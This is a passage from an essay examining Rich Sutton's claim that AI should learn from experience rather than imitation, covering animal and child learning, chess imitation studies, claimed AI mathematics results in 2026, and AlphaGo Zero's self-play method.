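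If the weights are fixed, the refusal can still affect the model's estimates, because it is now part of the input. The model might estimate that a second refund offer has only a 0.3 chance of success and suggest a replacement instead. But the next customer's conversation starts with a fresh context, so the estimate goes back to 0.9. If a training algorithm uses the error to adjust the weights, the estimate for the next customer might start at 0.89, even though the refusal is no longer in the input.

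*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives an example of learning in context. A language model with fixed weights predicts the results of AI experiments from records of earlier ones, and its predictions improve when the records include the real outcomes of a few of the most promising new proposals. In *WMLLM* (2026), by contrast, an agent has to predict what its proposed solution will do before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of the training signal that changes its weights.

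Patel's example was a model that drops one approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. This is a weak counterexample, because the model is reacting only to its own text. A coding agent that rewrites its program after an unexpected test failure is a better one. Sutton was wrong if he meant that unexpected events don't change what a language model does next, but he was right that they don't change its weights in ordinary use. Whether a generally intelligent agent needs its weights to change in this way is a separate question. During pretraining, surprises constantly change the weights, but they are surprises about text that other people have already written.

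## Whether people and animals learn by imitation

Sutton and his critics both base arguments on how people and animals learn. When Patel suggested that children start by imitating the people around them, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said that animals have basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but none for imitation. If he is right, animals such as squirrels learn a great deal about the world without imitation, the method that language models mostly rely on.

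### No examples for the muscles

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the correct output, as pretraining pairs a text with its next token. An animal's outputs are muscle movements, and Sutton argues that nobody gives the animal examples of the correct ones. He said to Sequoia Capital that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil still has to find the movements that produce the word. Javed added that even copying Sutton's movements exactly wouldn't work, because they would make a different sound in Javed's mouth.

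Huang objected that she had gained her knowledge and skills through supervised learning in school. Sutton replied that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what people learn, and that people managed without it until a few hundred years ago, as squirrels still do. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he called language a small veneer on the surface.

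He is right that animals get no examples of muscle movements, but an animal can still copy the result of another's action and find the movements for itself. The brain may also do a kind of supervised learning without a teacher. Kenji Doya's *What Are the Computations of the Cerebellum, the Basal Ganglia and the Cerebral Cortex?* (1999) proposed that the cerebellum learns this way while the basal ganglia learn from reward. For instance, if the eyes turn too little to make up for a head movement, the image slips across the retina. The direction of the slip shows which way to correct the next movement, whereas a reward would show only how well the last one had gone.

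That signal comes from the animal's own senses, so it fits Sutton's definition of experience, but his claim that supervised learning never happens in nature seems too broad. The brain's learning rules are also less understood than he suggests. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* calls it an open question how the brain could implement back-propagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight in an artificial network.

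### Seals, cassava and bows

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks people owe their success mainly to copying. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes how Inuit hunters catch seals through the winter ice. The hunter finds a breathing hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covers the hole with snow except for a small gap, over which he places some down. When the down moves, he drives a harpoon with a detachable head blindly into the hole. He also needs fur clothing and a soapstone lamp to melt ice for drinking water. Becoming Human, a website on human origins, lists these among many other tools of the Central Inuit.

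Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. One of their cases is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. Boyd, in *Culture*, recounts that ice trapped the expedition for two winters and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in an area where the Central Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. In the Maclean's article *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich said that the men died because Franklin wouldn't consult the Inuit, whereas Roald Amundsen did so decades later. One disaster is weak evidence, and 129 newcomers would have been hard to feed whatever they knew, but Henrich has collected many similar cases.

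Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows more clearly why trial and error can fail. Henrich explained to Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that rinsing the root improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to build up in the body over the years. South American farmers developed a long process that removes the danger. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people ate it and fell ill. In reinforcement-learning terms, a cook who learned only from her own meals would probably stop at rinsing, because the reward comes at once and the penalty comes too late for her to connect it with the recipe.

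According to Henrich, the full recipe developed because families who processed the root more thoroughly stayed healthier and had more children, and other families copied them. People can copy a method without understanding why it works. Researchers who asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows found that the hunters understood some of the mechanics but not the importance of how the wood compresses, and that they had never tried other materials.

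So cultural knowledge also develops by trial and error, over generations, and imitation preserves the results. Patel put the seal example to Sutton, who said he thought about it the same way but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". They still disagree about how much it matters. Patel pointed out that no animal has gone to the moon, and if an engineer wants to reproduce that ability, what people have in common with squirrels won't be enough.

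Sutton's point about school gives his case little support, because people learned from each other long before there were schools. *Children and innovation* quotes an anthropologist's observation that Netsilik children in the Arctic learned "exclusively through observation and imitation", with no formal teaching, although it also describes Arctic children tinkering with toys. *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, a study of BaYaka foragers, describes teaching as pervasive across human societies. Some animals also learn from each other. Some populations of killer whales hunt seals and others hunt fish, and *Does culture shape hunting behavior in bonobos?* reports that each requires the whales to learn skilled techniques from those around them.

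### Newborns, children and chimpanzees

When Patel said that children watch people and try to say the same words, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported the classic experiment on imitation by young babies in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (1977). An adult showed babies aged 12 to 21 days gestures such as sticking out the tongue and opening the mouth. Observers scored videos of the babies without knowing which gesture each had seen, and found that the babies tended to make the matching one. In a second experiment, the babies had dummies in their mouths during the demonstration, so they couldn't respond until it was over. A baby can't see its own face, so the result suggested an inborn link between seeing a movement and making it. But the first experiment included only six babies and the second only twelve.

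Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks. They presented nine actions by a person, including facial expressions, hand gestures and sounds, and two displays of objects alone. The babies were as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture. The researchers could reproduce earlier findings of imitation by using only some of the comparisons, such as by comparing tongue movements after two of the displays and ignoring the rest.

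Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the new study had serious flaws and that its own data showed babies imitating tongue movements. Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, then combined 336 measurements from 26 articles and found a fairly large average effect. None of 13 differences in method explained why results varied so much, but the researchers' affiliation did predict the results. They concluded that either some laboratories use a method that detects a real effect, or researchers' choices in collecting and analysing the data have created a false one. Sutton's doubts about imitation in the first months are reasonable.

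It is much harder to doubt that older children imitate. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing because a barrier blocked it, and then put the stick through another opening to get the reward. When the box was opaque, both species copied the useless step. When it was transparent and the barrier was visible, the chimpanzees mostly left that step out, but the children kept copying it.

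The chimpanzees seem to have copied the method when they couldn't see how the box worked and worked directly toward the result when they could. The children's habit of copying every step wasted effort on this box, but it would have protected them if they were preparing cassava, because a cook can't see which steps remove the cyanide.

Adults are more selective. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* describes an experiment in which students designed virtual arrowheads over three seasons of 30 hunts and earned money according to their success. Before each hunt, they could copy one of five earlier players, whose scores they knew. In an earlier study with the same task, Western participants copied less often than would have earned them the most money.

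Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, accepts that people imitate but argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that they have to learn how. On her account, a child learns to connect the sight of a movement with the motor command for it by experiencing both together, as when the child watches her own hands, looks in a mirror or sees an adult copy her smile. People normally open their own hand faster when they see a hand opening than when they see one closing. In Heyes's experiment *Experience Modulates Automatic Imitation* (2005), people trained to close their hand whenever they saw one open, and to open it whenever they saw one close. The next day, they no longer opened their hand faster when they saw one opening.

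This shows that experience can change the link, though training might also override an inborn link. If Heyes is right, Sutton can fairly say that imitation isn't a basic learning process, because children assemble it from simpler ones. But once they can imitate, they learn a great deal that way.

### How a finch learns its song

Songbirds fit neither Sutton's account nor a simple account of imitation. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult, usually his father, and memorises the song. He starts with something like babbling, and his song gradually grows closer to the one he heard, until it becomes fixed when he is about three months old. A bird that never hears an adult develops an abnormal song.

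A bird that has memorised a song still has to learn which muscles to move to sing it. In *The Role of Auditory Feedback in the Control of Vocalization in the White-Crowned Sparrow* (1965), Masakazu Konishi deafened young sparrows that had heard an adult's song but hadn't yet begun to sing. They never reproduced it, so a bird apparently has to hear its own attempts and compare them with what it remembers. The bird's brain makes these attempts vary. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee switched off one brain region in young zebra finches, and the birds' songs at once became much more uniform.

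Gadagkar and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, recorded from the neurons that seem to evaluate a bird's attempts at its song. While zebra finches sang, the researchers sometimes played a distorting sound over one syllable. The neurons' activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose when an expected distortion didn't come, even though the birds got no food for singing well. The error in temporal-difference learning follows the same pattern, since it is negative when things go worse than expected and positive when they go better.

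A finch therefore copies its goal from another bird and learns the movements by reinforcement, with its own judgement of the sound as the reward. Sutton says something similar about infants, who "may want to create the same sounds" although nobody shows them the movements. The finch is consistent with his claim that learners aren't shown how to move their muscles, but it contradicts his broader claim that animals have nothing like imitation. Its method differs from behaviour cloning, which would need a record of the other bird's muscle commands.

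### What an animal has at birth

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. Zador agrees with Sutton that children don't depend mainly on labelled examples. One image system of the time needed more than ten million, and a child would have to ask a question every second for nearly four months to collect that many. But he doubts that unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, can explain the rest on its own, because many animals have too little time to learn this way. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth.

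Zador's clearest evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and young raised by foster mothers of the other species still dug the burrows of their biological parents. He also explains why evolution should favour such inborn skills. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two are equal as adults, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month. Learning is more useful when conditions change too quickly for the genome to adapt. For example, a fruit-eater could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local ones are.

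The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador counts about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, since it has about three billion letters of two bits each. The genome has to specify general wiring rules instead, and Zador suggests that this limit may help, because compact rules are more likely to work in new situations. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so they seem to be born with the ability to make maps, though they have to learn each map.

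Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose reward is the number of offspring. By this account, animals' abilities still come ultimately from experience, but much of that experience was their ancestors'. Like Sutton, he thinks the step from a mouse to a person may be smaller than the step from current AI to a mouse. On this view, the squirrel is a sensible target for researchers but a poor example of learning from scratch, because it starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection.

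### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, used a similar argument in reply to Sutton. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes and can't have learned this by reinforcement. Developers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text instead, which he called "crappy evolution". He described the result as less like an animal than like a "ghost", a purely digital thing that mimics people. His essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

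Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining gives a model facts and also builds circuits for learning in context, which are closer to what evolution provides. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. Nobody has yet shown how to separate the facts from this core cleanly. Karpathy also said that people hardly use reinforcement learning except for motor skills, which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's view, but he offered no experimental evidence for it.

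In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, whereas developers first pretrain an imitator and then train it with rewards. He accepted that no machine-learning method exactly matches how people learn from their culture.

Animals become intelligent without reading the internet, so human text can't be necessary in principle. But no animal starts with random weights, as Ineffable Intelligence reportedly plans for its system, or with a library of other people's sentences. Zador argues that a machine able to do what people do will have to be built on the same principles as a brain. He wrote in the same paper that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, but language models have since surpassed four-year-olds in language and much reasoning, using methods very unlike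 those of biology. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that biology is a source of inspiration but not a constraint. Experiments on machines are needed to determine whether pretraining gives them a useful prior.

The argument about muscles is also much weaker when the learner is a language model. The model's training text and its output are both made of tokens, so it gets direct examples of an output, which an animal never does. Animals may learn without such examples only because nobody could supply them. Robots are closer to the squirrel's position, but engineers can still steer a robot by remote control and record the motor commands.

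## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it copies

A language model gets direct examples of the output it should produce, but people wrote most of those examples. According to the ceiling claim, imitating people can't by itself take a system far beyond them. Silver and Sutton support this claim with three arguments, some stronger than others.

One argument is that useful human data is running out. Silver and Sutton write that developers have used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, but they give no estimate. A shortage would slow progress, but it wouldn't show that imitation stops at the human level, and developers can find ways to learn more from the same text. Silver and Sutton add that existing data can't contain new theorems or inventions. That is true by definition, but a theorem nobody has proved may still follow from theorems already in the data.

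Another argument is that people who rate a model's answers can't reward a strategy if they fail to see its merit. This limits reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes after imitation. The limit depends on the raters' judgement, which may be better than their own performance, since someone who can't compose a tune can often pick the better of two. Rewards from a test suite that runs the model's code don't depend on raters' judgement.

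The third argument is that an imitator copies the errors people share. Silver used a flat Earth as an example in an interview with WIRED in April 2026. If everyone who wrote a model's training text believed that the Earth was flat, the model would lower its loss by agreeing with them. The text might include sailors' reports that a ship's hull disappears over the horizon before its mast, and a model that reasoned from those reports could reach a different conclusion. But if nobody had recorded any relevant observations, someone would have to make them to discover the error.

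### Better than any of the players

An imitator can surpass the people it copies, at least in a simple hypothetical case. Suppose that in every chess position, 60% of players choose the right move and 20% choose each of two wrong ones. A perfect imitator learns these probabilities. If it picks moves at random according to them, it is right 60% of the time, like the average player, but if it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time.

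Developers can choose anything between these extremes with a setting called the temperature, τ. In the usual method, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. The right move's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.82 at τ = 0.5, and to about 0.98 at τ = 0.25.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when sampling at a low temperature lets a model beat every expert it learned from. They assumed that each expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. At a temperature of 1, the imitator's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's. This proves the ceiling claim in this setting. But if always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best expert, the imitator also beats that expert at low enough temperatures.

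An imitator that picks the most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, one player might always find the right move in the opening and move at random in the endgame, while another does the reverse. In an opening position with 20 legal moves, the right move has an average probability of (1 + 0.05)/2, or 0.525, and each of the others has 0.025. A model that always picks the most likely move will play both phases perfectly, even without being told which player to copy in each phase.

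Zhang and colleagues then tried this with real players. They trained small transformers to predict the moves in about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess site. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

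At a temperature close to zero, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%, so the first model was much stronger than the best players in its data, though still an ordinary amateur. With the lower temperature, it chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a weak player is liable to blunder.

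The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to average out. In common positions, they found that the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in that way. They also warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

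### When most people make the same mistake

Averaging makes a shared mistake worse. If 70 of 100 players make the same wrong move and 30 find the right one, an imitator is right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and always wrong at a temperature near zero.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around this. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts with some true and some false beliefs about it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, the model could average them out. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

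An imitator can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. If doctors write most of the text about a disease, the right answer can be the most common one in the training data even though most of the public would get it wrong. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts, this kind of selection works only if the better-informed one is over-represented, on balance, on the questions where their knowledge differs. Silver's flat-Earth society has no better-informed group to over-represent.

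They also describe a way for an imitator to answer questions that none of its sources could. Suppose one expert knows which town a woman was born in, and another knows which country the town belongs to. Neither can name her country of birth, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to. The experts' writing has to be varied enough for this to work, and the facts have to be true. If everybody puts the town in the wrong country, the model will get her country of birth wrong too.

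The ceiling claim therefore depends on what "beyond people" means. An imitator can outperform every individual it learned from, because their errors differ and it can combine their knowledge. It is much harder to see how imitation alone could correct a mistake that everyone makes, or supply a fact that nobody has observed and that doesn't follow from what people have written. Silver and Sutton's stronger statement, that agents trained on human judgements can't go beyond existing human knowledge, is about what people know collectively. The chess experiment doesn't test that statement, but recent work in mathematics comes closer to doing so.

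### New mathematics in 2026

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains why the claim was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, said that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, which was useful but is what we would expect if an imitator can't surpass the people it copies.

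The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are a better test, because they claim new results. They came in 372 groups, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, in tests that OpenAI says it expanded because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy. If each group settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of those it attempted. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results closest to computer science, includes a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour a plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. People had ruled out four colours in 2018.

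Checking has been uneven. OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without a Lean version.

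Even a verified proof can be hard to learn from. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof had a Lean certificate but that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. In late November, 72news.ru's *Математики обеспокоились способностью ИИ решать сложные задачи* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that nobody had yet verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose own work that proof simplifies, didn't know whether anyone understood it.

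OpenAI has also claimed results on problems that carry million-dollar prizes. In September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code proves the result differently from the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the accusation is true, the solution is weaker evidence that the model can make its own discoveries.

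On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can be. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the disproof has a Lean version and that three specialists will lead an independent check. OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the prize rules explicitly exclude the kind of existence proof OpenAI had produced.

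The most thoroughly checked of the famous results came from Alpöge at Anthropic, who announced on 20 November that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how his colleagues cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also came out well. Formal recognition will take longer, and Rubinstein's account of the ideas for human readers is 265 pages long and still unfinished.

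If even a few of these proofs are correct, systems that began by imitating people have gone beyond existing human knowledge. The ceiling claim is about imitation alone, and these models were also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), so the proofs don't refute it. Nobody has published a comparison showing what the models could prove without RL. There is a separate dispute over whether RL adds abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

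The results count more clearly against the starting-point claim, because imitating text did not prevent these models from making discoveries. They also fit the data claim, at least for mathematics. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. A defender of pretraining could say much the same, since the model learned about those structures from text.

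### Producing an idea and judging it

In June 2026, Sutton objected that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. This objection concerns evaluation rather than the limits of the data. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he wants agents to handle variation, evaluation and selection for themselves. A pure imitator produces variation but has no measure of success.

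An outside check can supply that measure. Suppose an imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a valid proof of some theorem on each attempt. In 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and Lean can pick it out from the failures. Together they can discover a proof that nobody knew, without any reinforcement learning or change to the imitator's weights. Sutton could fairly reply that Lean did the evaluating, but then his argument is a reason to connect a language model to a checker and doesn't show that the model is useless for discovery.

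Lean does only part of the evaluation, though. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether it was worth proving. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own questions, because the questions were so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion. If they are right, the model did some of this evaluation too. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae.

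Language models can also judge written arguments, though it is uncertain how reliably. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Until experts settle whether the proof is correct, no one can tell whether the model's judgment was right.

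Sutton's objection has more force outside mathematics. A proof checker couldn't have corrected Silver's flat-Earthers, because no axiom of logic rules out a flat Earth. They would have had to measure shadows in two distant cities at noon, or watch a ship sail away.

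## The historical argument: methods without human knowledge have won before

Sutton also has a historical reason for expecting experience to win. Researchers have often built their own knowledge into AI systems, and simpler methods with more computing power have later overtaken those systems. In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from this pattern that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, "by a large margin".

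### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching a huge number of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they dismissed the winning method as "brute force". Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, but programs succeeded only when they combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

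The other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, early programs detected edges or simple solid shapes that researchers had specified, whereas modern networks learn which features to detect.

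Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can keep using more computation. Search works through possible actions and their consequences, and learning adjusts a system from data. A faster computer would only apply a hand-written chess rule, such as one about keeping the king safe, more quickly. Sutton told Patel that in the early days of AI, researchers called search and learning "weak" methods because they used only general principles, and called methods full of human knowledge "strong".

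He attributes the repeated mistake to how short research projects are. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold in three years and about a thousandfold in 15. A researcher with three years sees little of that growth, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve the program. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the additions have made the program too complicated to benefit fully from faster computers. By then the researchers are also committed to the approach.

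### AlphaGo without the human games

The strongest evidence for this pattern comes from Silver's work at DeepMind, where AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that its developers first trained it to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs. According to the course notes *AlphaGo*, the resulting network predicted about 57% of expert moves and played like a strong amateur. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

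In October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned without imitating human games. It was given the rules and started with random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

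### How self-play produces its own training targets

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces two outputs, both of which are useless at first. One is a probability p(a) for each possible move a. The other is an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program explores hundreds of variations from the current position without playing them on the real board. At each step of a variation it chooses the move with the highest value of

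Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n(a) grows, so the search gradually concentrates on moves that have led to good positions. When a variation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

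Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. The search finds that A loses a group of stones four moves later. Out of 800 variations, it ends up spending 160 on A, 600 on B and 40 on other moves, which gives proportions of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The program uses these proportions, written π(a), to choose its move, and also stores them. At the end of the game the rules supply the result z, which is +1 or −1 for each stored position, depending on whether the player to move went on to win. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

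(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's proportions, so next time the network will favour B straight away and the search can spend its effort looking further ahead. The better network makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better targets.

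The second part has the same form as the loss in behaviour cloning, so AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation. But it copies its own search, which usually plays better than the network alone because it examines what each move leads to. A language model in pretraining copies text whose quality stays the same as the model improves.

### How much the human games mattered

The 100–0 score overstates the effect of dropping human games, because DeepMind changed several other things as well. Silver and Hassabis explain that earlier versions used two networks, some hand-designed board features, and fast random games to help judge a position. AlphaGo Zero used one network, took only the stones as input, and played no random games. It ran on 4 of Google's AI processors, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee.

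The team's paper in *Nature* describes a cleaner test, in which they trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did and was the stronger player at first, but the self-play network was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence that predicting people's moves and finding the best move are different tasks. But the human-trained network never went on to learn from its own games, so the test compares self-play with imitation alone and doesn't show which is the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

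AlphaGo Master is more relevant to that question because it started from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Manning's *AlphaGo Zero*, a textbook chapter, describes Master's games as full of surprising moves that people didn't play. On DeepMind's chart, the version that beat Lee has a rating of about 3,700, Master about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero just over 5,000. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, so the difference between Master and Zero is real. But Master had already made most of the improvement over the version that beat Lee, and it also differed from Zero in other ways, such as its hand-made features, so starting from human games held it back somewhat at most.

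### One method for three games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it used less knowledge of the game. AlphaGo Zero got more training examples from each game by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change how good a Go position is. AlphaZero didn't do this, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

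*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess engine Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 processors generating its practice games. Deep Blue had won by searching more than its predecessors, but AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won because it had learned to judge positions better. This still fits Sutton's lesson, since he told Sequoia Capital that the field does need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation.

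The chess record is less favourable to Sutton in another respect, because it shows that the long-run failure he describes for built-in knowledge can take decades. Twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess programs still combined search with human knowledge. Stockfish evaluated positions by rules that people had written and tuned. *Learning to Play* says that game-specific methods had worked well in chess and shogi, while nobody had managed to write good rules for Go.

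### Which kind of human knowledge lost

Patel pointed out to Sutton that many people use *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building larger language models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the essay's lesson. He considers them a positive example because training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computation. He expects them to become a negative example because the internet is finite and the world is far larger than anything people have written down.

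In each case Sutton cites in "The Bitter Lesson", a more general method had already won when he wrote. The claim that language models will also be overtaken is a forecast, because no system trained only on its own experience has yet surpassed them at the work they do.

The essay's losing systems also used a different kind of human knowledge, namely rules that researchers had written down about phonemes, edges or good chess moves. The winning systems in speech and vision learned from recordings and images, often ones that people had transcribed or labelled. In those fields, learning from human data beat hand-written rules, and language models look much more like the winners than the losers. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the essay owed at least as much to his experience of symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, as to recent events.

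The lesson counts against pretraining only if it applies to examples of what people do, as well as to rules that people write. The AlphaGo programs are the clearest support for applying it to examples, but they come from a single game.

### "Always"

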